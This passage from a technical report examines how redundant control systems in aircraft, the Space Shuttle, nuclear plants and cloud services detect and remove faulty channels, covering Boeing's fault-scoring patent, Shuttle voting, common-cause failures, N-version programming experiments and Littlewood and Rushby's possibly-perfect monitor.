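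The right cap on removals depends on spare capacity. If ten servers each run at 70 per cent of their limit and health checks remove three, the other seven must run at 100 per cent. Removing a fourth would require the remaining six to run at about 117 per cent. Those six would respond slowly, fail their own health checks and be removed too, so four false reports would bring down the whole group. A cap of three prevents this, and a cap of two leaves some margin.

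When the reports are true, the cap can keep broken servers in service. If five of the ten servers are broken and the cap is three, two of the seven left in service are broken, and they receive about 29 per cent of requests. A website user can often try again and reach a working server, so the cap is an easy choice for most online services.

The choice is much harder for a flight control. Let *q* be the probability that the last remaining computer is really faulty, given that it has reported a fault. Let *W* be the harm if a faulty computer stays in control, and *N* the harm if no computer does. Keeping the computer costs *qW* on average, while disconnecting it costs *N* whether it is faulty or not. Keeping it is therefore better when

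*q* < *N* / *W*

On Flight 202, *N* was the loss of the stopping aids. *W* might have been a rudder driven to its limit at 140 knots, which could send the aircraft off the side of the runway. If *W* were a hundred times as harmful as *N*, the last computer should stay connected only if the chance that it was really faulty was below 1 per cent. Two identical trips in the preceding second would make such a low chance plausible. A designer would still have to show a regulator that the chance was that low, even counting shared faults that make the computers calculate wrongly together.

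An aircraft can also disconnect a computer from some functions and keep using it for others. On Flight 202, only the rudder orders had differed, but the aircraft lost its spoilers, reversers and automatic brakes. A computer that gave up only the rudder would have preserved them. The AFTI/F-16 already had a similar rule for commands to its control surfaces. A channel could fail for one or two of the seven surfaces and was removed entirely only after failing for three.

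A cap on removals also requires something to count them. A load balancer can do this because it monitors the whole group. Facebook's name servers each applied the withdrawal rule independently, and the failure that triggered it had also cut the backbone between their sites. A server therefore couldn't use the backbone to detect that all the others were withdrawing too. Such a system needs a cap set before the failure, such as a standing rule that certain sites never withdraw, whatever their own checks report.

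## Can the channel judged healthiest be unable to act, or impossible to remove?

Some flight control systems also keep a unit in service whatever the health reports show. *Fault scoring and selection circuit and method for redundant system*, a patent granted to Boeing in 1985, describes a circuit that always leaves one of three flight computers in control, even if all three appear faulty. The inventors considered an unhealthy computer better than none. This rule prevents successive handovers from ending with no computer selected, as happened at Taipei, but the circuit's choice of computer then matters a great deal.

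### How the circuit scores health

The circuit receives nine yes-or-no signals. Three are self-test results, one from each computer, and six are results of cross-tests, in which each computer tests the other two. In the preferred version, one computer has another run a short program and compares the result with a stored answer. A failed self-test adds two points to a computer's fault score and a failed cross-test adds one, but the score is capped at two. The computer with the lowest score takes control.

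Three more rules refine the choice:

- The circuit ignores cross-tests from a computer that has failed its own self-test.
- It remembers past faults, so a computer with a clean record takes precedence over one that has recovered. It clears this memory only when all three computers have recorded the same level of fault.
- It changes computers only if another one has a lower score, because unnecessary switching adds risk.

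The inventors gave self-tests more weight because they had observed, though they give no figures, that a failed computer is less likely to pass its own test than a neighbour's. The observation is plausible when the neighbour's test is only a short program with a known answer, but it does not help against a fault that corrupts the self-test.

Zhang and Pan, in *A Study on Fault Tolerance Technology of Flight Control Computer*, rank the three channels of a drone's computer by what their data still allow them to do. A level 0 channel has everything it needs for the mission, a level 1 channel can fly and navigate, a level 2 channel can only keep the drone stable, and a level 3 channel is unsafe. A fault in the processor, memory, power supply or watchdog also puts a channel at level 3. The channel with the lowest level takes control, and the lowest-numbered channel wins a tie. If all three are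 unsafe, they tie at level 3 and channel 1 flies the drone. Zhang and Pan mention hundreds of simulation tests, but they don't report how often the ranking chose the right channel.

### A top score with a broken output wire

Suppose Boeing's circuit controls the elevator in the running example. Each computer drives its own actuator, and a clutch connects the actuator to the elevator only while that computer is in control. Early in the flight, a brief disturbance makes computer 1 fail one cross-test, and computer 2 takes over. An hour later, computer 2 fails its self-test and computer 3 takes over, but the wire from computer 3 to its actuator is broken.

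| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-test | passed | failed | passed |
| Failed cross-tests | one, earlier in the flight | none | none |
| Fault score | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Able to control the elevator | yes | not reliably | no |

The elevator stops responding, but none of the nine signals changes. Computer 3 still passes its self-test and returns the right answers to its neighbours, because neither test uses the broken wire. No computer can have a score below zero, so the rule against unnecessary switching keeps computer 3 in control until it fails a test for some other reason. Computer 1 could fly the aircraft, but the point from its earlier fault stays on its record. The example is invented, but the scoring rules come from the patent.

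Connecting the computers to the actuators differently could avoid this. In one arrangement in the patent, a switch connects the selected computer to all three actuators, so a break in the wire to one of them need not disable the elevator. In another, separate input and output units let a computer send commands to an actuator in a different channel. Computer 3 could then use computer 1's actuator, but only if something first detected that computer 3's own actuator was not responding.

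### What feedback from the elevator adds

A position check like the one Airbus uses would detect the broken wire. Suppose computer 3 orders the elevator to move from 2 degrees to 4, and the surface can move at 20 degrees per second, so it should arrive in about a tenth of a second. If the position sensor still reads 2 degrees after half a second, something between the computer and the surface has failed. If this result adds two points to computer 3's score, control returns to computer 1, whose score is one.

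The check works only when the order changes. During a steady cruise with the elevator at 2 degrees, a broken wire may produce no difference between order and position. The check also can't test a standby channel, because the standby actuator isn't connected to the elevator. In the example, the position sensor could therefore reveal the fault only after computer 3 had taken over. Finding it earlier would require moving the actuator with its clutch open and measuring the actuator's own movement.

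Acting on the result can also mean replacing a working computer. If the elevator's hinge jams, computer 3 will fail the check, and so will computer 1 when it takes over, although both are working. The system therefore needs to identify which part has failed as well as detect the failure.

*Critical Fault Patterns Determination in Fault-Tolerant Computer Systems* (McCluskey and Losq, 1978) analyses ARCS, a three-channel system for commercial aircraft. ARCS compares the three computers' commands with each other, and does the same with the electric currents that drive their servos, the devices that move the flaps. Each current depends on the difference between the flap's ordered and actual positions, so a servo that isn't moving its flap correctly draws a different current from the others. If the commands agree but the currents don't, ARCS disengages the servo whose current differs. A jammed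 flap should affect all three currents similarly, so comparing currents would be less likely to single out a working channel.

McCluskey and Losq define a channel as valid if it produces correct commands, so a valid channel may still have a faulty actuator. They keep the two conditions separate because one computer controls several surfaces. A computer with a broken wire to the elevator may still be the best choice for the ailerons. To represent this, the computer needs a separate score for each surface. Murphy and Clelford (1981), in *Selective disablement in fail-operational, fail-safe multi-computer control system*, describe a design for aircraft such as helicopters that follows the same principle. Each computer compares its commands with their effect and, if they don't match, switches off only the affected output.

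Zhang and Pan include data from the drone's steering gear in their ranking and count a channel without valid steering data as unsafe. They don't specify whether "valid" means that a control surface has moved or only that the steering gear has answered a message. If an answer is enough, a broken rod between the steering gear and the surface would not affect the ranking.

### The valve light at Three Mile Island

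An indicator light that showed a command but not its effect contributed to the worst accident at an American nuclear power plant. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania opened to reduce the pressure in the reactor's cooling system. The control system then cut power to the valve's solenoid, which should have let the valve close, but the valve stuck open. The light in the control room showed only whether the solenoid had power. When it went out, the operators thought the valve had closed.

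Cooling water escaped for more than two hours before the staff closed another valve in the same line. By then, part of the reactor core was no longer under water, and about half of the core eventually melted. Temperature sensors on the pipe beyond the relief valve gave high readings, but the staff were used to those because of an earlier leak. US regulators later required plants to show the position of such valves directly.

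The light worked correctly, as did computer 3's self-test in the elevator example. A second light connected to the same solenoid would also have gone out.

### Gray failures in cloud services

Large computing services have a version of this problem when a component is only partly broken. *Gray Failure: The Achilles' Heel of Cloud-Scale Systems* (Huang et al., 2017) describes failures in Microsoft's Azure service that users noticed but health checks did not detect. The paper calls this mismatch "differential observability".

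In one case, a storage server was running out of space, but a bug in its resource reporting hid this from the program that distributed the work. The program kept sending it data, and the server crashed and restarted. Restarting didn't free any space, so it crashed again. Eventually another check detected the repeated restarts and removed the server. Its work went to other servers, and those that were also short of space failed too.

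The health check tested whether the server was running, but a running server can still be unable to store a file. A check that stores a small test file and reads it back comes closer to testing what users need, although it could still pass when a large file would fail. It would also add work to a server that was already overloaded.

### Engine controls with two computers

Many aircraft engines have two control computers, only one of which is in control at a time. On the Diamond DA62, a light aircraft, operating hours normally determine which computer is in control when the voter switch is set to automatic, according to *Airplane Description* in its flight manual. This spreads use between the two computers but gives no information about the valves and injectors they drive.

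An incident on the aircraft F-HCTE shows how a selection rule can choose the wrong channel. Aviation Safety Network's *Wikibase Occurrence # 294747*, which cites the French accident investigation bureau BEA, describes a fault in a pipe used to measure air pressure at the right engine's intake. The fault gave channel B a false measurement while channel A was in control. When the system detected a deviation, it automatically switched to channel B and used the false value to regulate the engine, which lost power. The fault was in a measurement rather than an actuator, but here too the selection logic gave control to a channel that couldn't regulate the engine correctly.

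The engine was running an outdated version of the software. A newer version waits half a second longer before it identifies a failure in the active channel. The inactive channel therefore identifies its own failures first, and the system doesn't switch to a channel that is already degraded. The delay may be a drawback when the active channel is faulty, because that channel can stay in control for an extra half-second. If both channels count the same disagreement as a failure, the delay could also lead the system to choose a faulty active channel over a working spare.

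### When a faulty unit blocks the data bus

A faulty channel can also prevent working channels from acting. The three computers in the running example have separate wires to the elevator, but many systems save weight by using a data bus, a shared connection on which units take turns to transmit. If computer 3 transmits continuously, its signals collide with those from computers 1 and 2. Computers 1 and 2 can then no longer reach the actuators, even though they are calculating correctly. If the computers also use the bus to agree on which one to remove, they can't remove computer 3.

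*Prevention of Design Flaws in Multicomputer Systems*, a McDonnell Douglas study for NASA during the development of the Space Shuttle, lists this among the design flaws that can disable a whole redundant system. Its survey of aircraft, spacecraft and ground systems found no example. That is weak evidence that such failures are rare, because the study made no special search for them and manufacturers were reluctant to release information about failures. The survey also found no aircraft that used shared buses as extensively as the Shuttle would.

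Engineers can prevent the problem with a bus guardian, a separate device that connects a unit to the bus only when it is that unit's turn. Suppose four units share the bus in a 10-millisecond cycle, with 2.5 milliseconds each. If computer 3 transmits continuously, its guardian blocks it for the other 7.5 milliseconds, so the other three units can communicate normally.

The guardian needs its own clock, because a shared clock that runs fast would shift the transmission and the permitted time together. The guardian can also fail by sticking closed, which stops a working computer from transmitting, or by sticking open, which goes unnoticed until the computer transmits at the wrong time. Technicians therefore have to test deliberately for a guardian that is stuck open. A guardian that controls only timing will let through a wrong elevator command that arrives on time.

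The Shuttle reduced the danger by dividing bus traffic among its computers. According to Sklaroff, the buses for flight-critical sensors and controls came in groups of four. Each of the four computers sent commands on one bus in a group and listened on the other three. But software made these assignments, and the hardware allowed every computer to transmit on all 24 buses, so the separation depended partly on each computer transmitting only on its assigned buses.

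### Faults in the switch

The selection circuit can also make a computer impossible to remove. Boeing's circuit selects a computer with a two-bit code, which has four possible values for three computers. The spare value also selects computer 3, so every possible output selects one of the computers.

Suppose that 00 selects computer 1, 01 selects computer 2, and both 10 and 11 select computer 3. If the first bit sticks at 1, the circuit can output only 10 or 11, so computer 3 stays in control whatever its score. The patent claims that its circuit can't be a single point of failure. That is true in the sense that some computer is always selected, but one stuck bit can still make the selection permanent.

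Each computer also has its own decoder, which reads the code and enables that computer if the code matches. A decoder stuck in the "enabled" position could leave its computer in control alongside the one the circuit selected.

A longer shutdown chain has more places to fail. In ARCS, a watchdog that detects a stopped computer signals the servo monitor, which should operate a switch that shuts off the servo. McCluskey and Losq point out that a faulty servo monitor may receive this signal and do nothing. They also note that a computer can be out of use in one channel and active in another. For example, the other two channels may ignore its data while it continues to drive its own servo.

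The logic that handles removals can fail even if each part works. TAGS, an experimental helicopter control system, had three computers, and its software could not handle a second computer failure within three calculation cycles of the first. According to McDonnell Douglas, all three shut down because of this oversight, and the pilot had to use the mechanical controls to avoid a crash. Sklaroff cites the same program as flight proof that three ordinary computers can tolerate a fault, which is compatible with McDonnell Douglas's account because the claim was about a single fault.

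### Who should have the authority to remove a computer?

A computer that can disable itself does not need the others to agree, but it has to detect its own fault. Murphy and Clelford give this authority to each of two identical computers. If the computers' results differ, each one runs further tests on itself. If one finds a fault, it shuts down and informs the other, which continues alone. If neither finds a fault, each disables the other and then itself.

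They wanted to avoid a weakness in an earlier two-computer design, in which a faulty computer could decide that the good one was unreliable and take over. Under their rule, a faulty computer can't take control this way, but it can cause both computers to be taken out of service. With the numbers used earlier to explain coverage (one fault per thousand flights for each computer and self-tests that catch 99 per cent of faults), this would happen on about 20 flights in a million. That may be acceptable if the pilot can fly without the computers, but an aircraft with no other controls would be lost.

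Letting other computers decide avoids complete reliance on self-tests, but the result depends on how many of them must agree. Suppose computer 3 in the Boeing system has a fault that makes it misread its neighbours' answers. It passes its own self-test and its neighbours' short program, but records both neighbours as failed. Computers 1 and 2 then have one point each against them, computer 3 has none, and control passes to the only faulty computer. A rule that ignored a single adverse cross-test would prevent this, but it would also ignore a real fault that only one neighbour had detected.

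A crew can consider evidence that the computers don't have, such as the feel of the aircraft or the view from the window. McDonnell Douglas found that designers had divided authority between the crew and the system in different ways. On the Lockheed L-1011 airliner, the system disconnected a failed string of equipment automatically, and the crew normally only monitored the process. The B-1 bomber also disconnected strings automatically, but the pilot could reconnect one if its failure indication cleared. In all the systems surveyed, a computer kept running after it was taken off line, so it was available if it recovered.

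Switching computers manually doesn't help if the fault is somewhere else. During a 2017 flight of a Diamond DA40, a warning light came on for the engine control computer and the engine could not exceed 60 per cent of its speed range. The crew selected the other computer "without noticeable change", according to the preliminary account in BEA's *Serious Incident to the Diamond DA40 registered F-GUVM*. Resetting the system didn't help either. They landed safely, but the engine stopped while the aircraft was taxiing. The account doesn't give the cause. In another case that BEA cites, Dutch investigators traced a total loss of engine power to a short circuit on a power cable.

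### The Shuttle with four computers

The Shuttle combined all three forms of authority. Its four flight-critical computers received the same inputs and ran the same program in step, so their outputs should have matched exactly. Sklaroff explains how they identified a failed computer:

1. In each calculation cycle, every computer added up its critical commands and sent the total to the others. This used less than 0.2 per cent of the processor's capacity.
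2. Each computer compared the totals bit by bit. If another computer's total differed from its own twice in a row, it voted that computer as failed. It also did so if the other computer didn't collect data from its assigned sensors in time.
3. The votes travelled on dedicated wires, so a blocked data bus could not stop them. Each vote also lit an indicator for the crew.
4. A circuit in the computer under suspicion counted the votes. Two or more set a latch, which told the crew that the computer had failed and prevented it from voting against others.
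5. If the crew had enabled automatic removal, the latch also cut off the computer's transmissions. Otherwise, the crew could switch the computer off.

Software made the comparisons, because a computer that couldn't compare correctly would probably also calculate wrong outputs and be voted out. A dedicated circuit counted the votes, so a computer with faulty software could still receive a fault report from its neighbours. A fault in this circuit would not itself corrupt the flight commands, but it could hide a computer's failure or mark a working computer as failed. Each computer therefore ran a program to test its own circuit.

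The two-vote threshold protected good computers from a single faulty one when three or four were running. The faulty computer could vote against all the others, but none of them would receive a second vote. This protection depended on faults occurring one at a time, because two computers with the same fault could have voted out a good one.

The crew had time to decide because three good actuator channels could overpower a bad one, so wrong commands from one computer did not affect the flight. This protection was essential during launch and landing, when the system had to recover from a failure in less than a second.

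### The Shuttle with two computers

With only two computers left, neither could receive two votes, so self-tests had to settle any disagreement. Otherwise, the two actuator channels would push against each other.

Sklaroff gives figures for how many processor faults the self-tests could find. The effect on the Shuttle can be estimated with a simple formula. Suppose each of the two computers has a probability *p* of failing during the rest of the flight, and the self-test identifies a failed computer with probability *c*. The system is lost if exactly one computer fails and the self-test doesn't identify it, or if both fail:

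P(loss) = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) + *p*²

This is the formula in Sklaroff's appendix without false alarms. If *p* is 0.001 and the processor figures apply to the whole computer, the results are:

| Self-tests in use | Processor faults found | Processing time | Losses per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in hardware checks | 36.9% | none | 1,262 |
| With a watchdog timer | 68.5% | 0.005 ms | 630 |
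| With a short test in microcode | 88.7% | 0.15 ms | 227 |
| With a longer test program | 96.8% | 1.3 ms | 65 |

A single computer would be lost on 1,000 flights in a million. Two computers with only the hardware checks therefore do worse than one, because either can fail and the system usually can't tell which has. Two computers do as well as one when coverage is 50 per cent, the same as choosing at random. The designers accepted 88.7 per cent coverage in flight and used the longer program only before a computer joined the group, because they judged that it took too much storage and time to run during flight. The percentages leave out memory and power supplies, so the table shows how the options compare rather than the Shuttle's actual risk.

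Sklaroff estimates that, on a typical mission, removing the failed computer every time instead of half the time would cut the probability of losing the whole group by a factor of 5.5. He also claims that running two computers without ever removing a failed one is 5.5 times as risky as shutting one down arbitrarily. His formula doesn't support the second figure, because the probability of loss without any removal is 2*p* − *p*², which is at most twice *p*, the risk of a single computer failing.

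Removing a computer permanently also had a drawback, because many faults were only temporary. If temporary faults were twice as common as permanent ones, never restoring a computer would cause 16 times as many losses of the whole group as restoring computers continually. Restoring them only during quiet periods in orbit would cause 1.6 times as many. The designers chose to restore computers only in quiet periods and let the crew decide whether to do so, because restoring one during launch or landing would have taken too much computing capacity and complicated the operation.

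## Do independent monitors and cross-checks solve the problem?

The Shuttle's four main flight computers ran the same program, so comparing them could expose a broken computer but not a mistake in the program. NASA therefore installed a fifth computer with separately written software, which the crew could switch to by hand. Similarly, an independent monitor checks a unit's health so that the system doesn't have to rely on the unit's own report, but it helps only if whatever breaks the unit leaves the monitor working.

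A common-cause failure occurs when a single cause disables several channels. Engineers often estimate its effect with a beta factor, the share of a channel's failures whose cause would also disable the other channels. Suppose each of two channels fails on one demand in 1,000. If they fail independently, both fail on one demand in a million. If 5 per cent of the failures have a shared cause, both fail on about 51 in a million. Adding a third identical channel reduces this only to about 50 in a million, because the shared cause disables that channel too.

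### What has to be separate

Each kind of separation removes some shared causes and leaves others:

| What is separate | Shared cause this removes | What can still affect both |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | One supply fails and stops the unit and its monitor together | Heat, water or lightning that reaches both boxes |
| Clock | One clock runs fast and misleads the processor and its watchdog alike | A timing signal that both clocks follow |
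| Sensors | One false reading enters both calculations | Conditions that disturb both sensors in the same way |
| Software and processor | One programming or chip design error appears in both | Similar mistakes by separate teams |
| Specification | Both programs faithfully follow the same wrong rule | A shared misunderstanding of how people will use the system |
| Authority to act | The faulty unit blocks its own removal | A fault in a switch or actuator that both use |

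On Qantas Flight 72, separate lanes received the same false angle of attack. Failures of identical software are also well documented. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes an outage at NATS, the British air traffic control company, in which a software fault shut down the main flight server. The standby server ran the same software and shut down too, and the outage affected up to 1,900 flights. The paper also describes a military aircraft whose computers all failed and restarted as it passed the speed of sound. The pilot didn't notice because the aircraft had enough momentum to coast until the computers restarted.

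Dissimilar equipment can keep a fault in one type of computer from disabling the whole system, as happened on an Airbus A320. The aircraft's two elevator and aileron computers use one type of processor, and its spoiler and elevator computers use another. Each type of computer has a command lane and a monitor lane that run different programs, making four programs in all. On one flight before the end of 1992, the air conditioning failed and both elevator and aileron computers overheated because their batch had a component that did not meet the required temperature range. The spoiler and elevator computers took over.

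Separating the specification is harder. Boeing originally wanted separate teams to write the software for each type of processor in the 777's flight computers. According to Ashmore and colleagues, teams on an earlier project had needed to ask so many questions about the requirements that they lost their independence. Most of the dissimilarity in the 777 therefore comes from its three types of processor and their compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions.

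The same limit applies to the newest nuclear systems. Limerick's digital protection system has independent divisions, but a design error in the platform could affect all of them. US nuclear guidance that Ashmore and colleagues quote warns about this type of error and says some form of diversity may be necessary. It also warns that several versions of a program may fail together if their programmers worked from the same requirements.

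### Why two dissimilar pairs can fail together

Using different processors does not help much if the designer puts them in the wrong places. *Digital fail operational automatic flight control system utilising redundant dissimilar data processing* (Yount, 1990), a Honeywell patent, gives the example of a system with two pairs of computers, where each pair compares a type A processor with a type B processor. If type A has a design error, A and B disagree in one pair, and that pair disconnects. The other pair also contains a type A processor, so the same error can disconnect all four computers.

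Yount uses three types of processor, arranged differently in two groups. One possible arrangement is:

| Group | Main processor | Compared with | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | A | C |

If a main processor disagrees with its partner, the group checks the reserve's result. If the main processor also disagrees with the reserve, the group disconnects. An error in type A therefore shuts down group 1, where A disagrees with both B and C, while group 2 drops A and continues with B and C. If the error is in type B, group 2 disconnects and group 1 continues.

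This works only if the three types do not make the same mistake, and processors of different types still need programs written by people.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

N-version programming, first proposed in the late 1970s, applies redundancy to software. Several teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting one another, and a voter takes the majority result. If the programs fail independently, two will seldom fail on the same input, so a system of three mediocre programs could be very reliable.

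Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1984 and published their full account in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students wrote 27 programs from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The programs had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, a task that came from an aerospace company. The students knew the purpose of the experiment and were told not to discuss the work with each other. They emailed questions about the specification, and if a question revealed a general flaw, every programmer received the answer.

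Each student had 15 sets of sample data for debugging. The finished program then had to pass 200 random tests, which differed between programs so that they would not filter out the same faults everywhere. Knight and Leveson ran the accepted programs on a million random inputs and compared all 241 results per input with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. They counted any difference as a failure.

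Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs, and six of those never failed. Most were better than the students who wrote them believed. The 21 students who estimated their own program's reliability gave figures from 75 to 100 per cent. But the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson restate their single conclusion, that the data reject independence for this problem at the 99 per cent confidence level.

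They also collect figures from other experiments. The last column below, calculated for this report, shows how often at least two of three programs would fail if they failed independently at the average rate.

| Failures per million inputs | One program | Three programs voting | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, 27 programs | 700 | 40 | 1.5 |
| NASA and four universities, 20 programs | 6,000 | 200 | about 110 |
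| Kelly at UCLA, 18 programs | 270,000 | 200,000 | about 180,000 |

Voting reduced failures by a factor of about 17 in Knight and Leveson's experiment, but would have reduced them by a factor of more than 400 if the programs had failed independently. The NASA programs came much closer to independence on average, although a statistical test rejected independence there too. Kelly's programs failed so often that voting could help little, though he may have chosen difficult inputs on purpose.

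### What the defenders of diversity replied

The strongest objections came from Algirdas Avižienis of UCLA and from his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Avižienis later helped write the standard definitions of fault, error and failure. The four make three main arguments in the passages that Knight and Leveson quote.

They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested casual classroom programming instead of N-version programming, which needs strict rules for isolating the teams and controlling their communication. Joseph added that 200 acceptance tests were too few. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the method as Avižienis had published it, and that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. Joseph is right that 200 tests would usually miss rare faults, since a program with the average failure rate would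 pass all of them about 87 per cent of the time. But these tests were only meant to screen out unsuitable programs, and the programmers had already done their own testing.

The defenders also pointed to their own later experiment, in which six teams wrote programs in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson objected that the experiment didn't report whether programs failed on the same input, which matters because voting compares outputs. In Knight and Leveson's own programs, faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the code, had caused failures on the same inputs. After acceptance, the defenders found another 11 faults, two of them identical. Shared faults thus made up a larger proportion of the faults that testing missed than of those removed before acceptance, though the numbers are tiny.

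Joseph's best point is that Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever a majority of the programs were wrong, even if they gave different wrong answers. A voter could detect such a three-way disagreement and withhold its output. Knight and Leveson answered that a program that produces no output when it should has also failed. Who is right depends on the system. A railway signal can turn red when its programs disagree, so detecting the disagreement is enough, but an aircraft's elevator still needs a command.

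The NASA experiment is especially important in this dispute because Kelly worked on it and, according to Knight and Leveson, its development method was close to the one the defenders recommended. Kelly and Knight both co-wrote the team's journal paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991). But all of these experiments used programs much less reliable than flight software, so they can't show how much diversity would add there.

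Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that more testing cannot justify the assumption of independent failures at the reliability that life-critical systems need. Even for a single program, engineers would have to run it for about three billion hours, or some 340,000 years, without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in a billion hours.

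Cost also used to limit the method, since five versions cost about five times as much as one. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made programs so cheap that people have begun experimenting with many implementations of one specification. These cheaper versions are not necessarily independent, because programs from one model, or from models with similar training, may contain the same mistakes.

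### Why separate programmers fail on the same inputs

Programs written independently can still fail together because some inputs are harder to handle than others. Suppose one input in 100 is hard, and each of two programs fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and on none of the others. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures on hard inputs are independent, both fail on one hard input in 100, which is one input in 10,000. Multiplying their overall failure rates would have given one in a million.

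Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula from earlier work on this idea. If programs A and B fail with probabilities *p*A and *p*B,

P(both fail) = *p*A × *p*B + Cov(θA, θB)

Here θA is the probability that a program from team A's development process fails on a particular input, and θB is the same for team B. The covariance measures how much the two teams tend to find the same inputs hard. It is zero if their difficulties are uncorrelated, and negative if each team tends to do well on the inputs the other finds hard. In the example it is 0.000099, which accounts for nearly all the joint failures.

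An assessor therefore needs to know the covariance as well as the two failure rates, and the covariance is hard to measure in practice. Littlewood and Rushby still consider the usual pessimism about diversity unfair. Experiments show that diversity can bring large benefits on average, and Airbus's diverse flight control software has had a very long service record with apparently no critical failure. But engineers lack a way to calculate the benefit for a particular system, so DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, treats different versions as additional protection, not as a reason to relax the other requirements.

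### Checks inside the program, or votes between programs?

A programmer can also write checks into a program, such as one that confirms an angle is within its possible range. Leveson, Cha, Knight and Shimeall compared such checks with voting in *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection* (1990). They gave 24 programmers the interceptor specification and asked each to design checks from it. Each programmer then received one of eight programs from the earlier experiment, studied the code and added checks. Three programmers worked separately on each program.

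The checks found faults that comparing all 28 programs on a million inputs had missed. Voting compares only the results that the programs submit, whereas a check can test an intermediate value before it affects the output. Voting on intermediate values would not be a good substitute, because separately written programs calculate the answer in different ways and their intermediate values need not match. Forcing them to match would remove the diversity that justified writing several programs.

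The quality of the checks varied widely between programmers, even on the same program. Some suitable checks missed an error because they were in the wrong place, and many reported errors that did not exist. Checks based on the specification alone did worse than a combination of specification-based and code-based checks. Adding checks also introduced new faults into some programs.

In a related method, the recovery block, the program saves its state, runs one version of a calculation and tests the answer. If the answer is unacceptable, the program returns to the saved state and tries another version. Ashmore and colleagues cite an experiment with a naval command and control system of about 8,000 lines, written by professional programmers, in which this mechanism dealt with 165 of 222 potential failures. The acceptance test is critical because the program keeps any wrong answer that passes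 it.

Voting and internal checks miss different faults, and a system can use both. But every added check needs testing for false alarms as carefully as for missed errors.

### A channel simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance problem by making the two channels very unequal. Their idea came from the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where either of two channels can shut down the reactor. The primary channel runs about 100,000 lines of code and has extensive self-tests. Assessors did not believe they could claim it was free of faults, and required it to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary channel is hard-wired and much simpler, so it is plausible to claim that it has no design faults.

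Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect". A perfect channel will never fail in a way that violates the critical safety requirement, however long it operates. It need not satisfy every line of a detailed specification, but it must meet the real safety requirement, even if the specification misstates it. The assessor gives a probability that the channel is not perfect.

Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let *p*A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and *p*B the probability that B is imperfect. The argument then runs as follows:

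1. If B is perfect, it shuts the reactor down whenever necessary. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A fails.
3. Whether B contains a flaw is a fixed fact about its design. It doesn't vary from one demand to the next, so a failure of A on a hard demand does not make it more likely that B has a flaw.
4. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied, and the system's probability of failure is at most *p*A × *p*B.

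Step 3 would not hold for two ordinary channels, because a failure of A suggests that the demand is hard, which makes a failure of B more likely. But if *p*A and *p*B are known, a failure of A doesn't change the probability that B is perfect.

In practice assessors have to estimate both numbers, and their estimates may be linked. If A fails in a test because its designers misunderstood the reactor, the assessors will also start to doubt B. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into one term, *C*, and assume that the system always fails if they are justified. The bound becomes approximately

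P(system fails) ≤ *C* + *P*A × *P*B

where *P*A and *P*B are now the assessors' estimates. The results below combine values from the range that Littlewood and Rushby discuss:

| Shared doubts, *C* | Complex channel fails, *P*A | Simple channel imperfect, *P*B | Failures per million demands, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 20 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 10.01 |
| 0.0000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.11 |

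The top row is their own example. In the middle row, the product of the two channel estimates is 1,000 times smaller, but the bound has only halved, because the shared doubts now make up almost all of it. Further work on either channel would be wasted until assessors had better reason to trust what the channels share. In the top two rows, *C* is one in 100,000, the lowest figure British nuclear assessors normally accept for common-cause faults.

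Assessors use different kinds of evidence for the two channels. They can estimate *P*A by running A on thousands of realistic random demands, which is feasible down to about one failure in 10,000. For B, they rely on its simplicity, on testing without failures and ideally on a mathematical proof that its program meets the requirement. A single failure in these final tests disproves the claim that B is perfect, and Littlewood and Rushby then want the whole channel replaced. They admit that nobody has much experience of estimating the probability that a channel is imperfect, so their suggested range for *P*B, between one in 100 and one in 10,000, is a judgement.

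### What a false alarm adds to the risk

Shutting down a reactor unnecessarily is expensive but normally safe, whereas an aircraft can't simply stop. Littlewood and Rushby therefore extend the model to a complex channel that controls the system and a simple monitor that raises an alarm if the channel violates a safety requirement. Something else then has to respond, such as a backup or the crew. The monitor can miss a real violation, or it can raise an alarm without one. The risk per hour is at most

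*c*₁ × (*M*₁ + *F*A × *P*₁) + *c*₂ × (*M*₂ + *F*B × *P*₂)

- *c*₁ is the harm from a missed violation, and *c*₂ the harm from a false alarm.
- *F*A is the rate at which the complex channel violates the requirement.
- *P*₁ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting violations, and *P*₂ the probability that it is imperfect at staying quiet.
- *F*B is the rate of false alarms if it is imperfect in that second way.
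- *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the rates of missed violations and false alarms due to equipment that the channel and the monitor share, such as a sensor.

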